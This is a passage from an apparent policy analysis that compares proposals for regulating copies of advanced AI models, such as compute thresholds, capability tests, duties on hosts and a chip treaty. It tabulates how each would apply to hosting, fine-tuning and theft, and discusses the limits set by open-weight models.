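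The threshold would also have to keep falling. Ansari estimates that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. If that continued for five years, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^22, which 100 H100s could complete in 12 days. Limits on post-training already have this problem, since a useful fine-tune takes that little compute today.

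Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether enforcement is technically possible, setting aside law, commerce and national sovereignty, which are probably the greater obstacles. Inspectors in every large data centre would learn a lot about companies' secrets and perhaps about their customers. Ordinary businesses run their models on the same chips that someone could use to fine-tune a dangerous one, so the burden would fall on many people who have no interest in building powerful AI.

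### What each proposal would do about a copy

The table shows how the six approaches would apply to the closed 2×10^26 example, assuming that each has become law with the triggers described above and that the host and the fine-tuner are small companies that train no large models themselves.

| Approach | A host serves an unchanged copy | A firm fine-tunes a copy with 10^23 FLOP | A thief runs a copy on rented chips |
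|---|---|---|---|
| Count more compute | No duty, unless the host's inference counts | No duty, since this is 0.05% of the original | No duty, unless inference counts |
| Lower threshold for reasoning models | No new duty | Unclear, but the model is already above 10^26 | No new duty |
| Measured capability | Depends on whether the law covers those who offer a model | Duty if the new version fails a test | Duty in theory |
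| Company spending | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Duties on those who serve | Duty while it serves enough users | Duty only if it serves the result | The thief would ignore the rules, but the chip company might have to check who is renting |
| Treaty on chips | Duty if its chips are covered | Duty, and perhaps a ban | Inspectors could stop it on monitored chips |

Proposals with wider coverage are mostly more intrusive. The company-based rule exempts small firms and doesn't cover copies, while the treaty could stop a thief but would put inspectors in other people's data centres. Duties on hosts fall between these, and some are not very intrusive. For example, a host that learns of a serious attack could have to tell the original developer and the regulator, without needing to read every prompt.

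Open-weight models limit what these proposals can achieve. Ansari's ratings cover large commercial providers, and Ansari acknowledges that no provider monitors someone who runs a published model on their own computer. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis. Rules for hosts would still affect large models like the 405B example, which few people can run at home, but they would matter less for small models that fit on one machine. If those small models become dangerous, the law would have to stop developers from publishing the weights, which would deny access to every honest user as well as to dangerous users.
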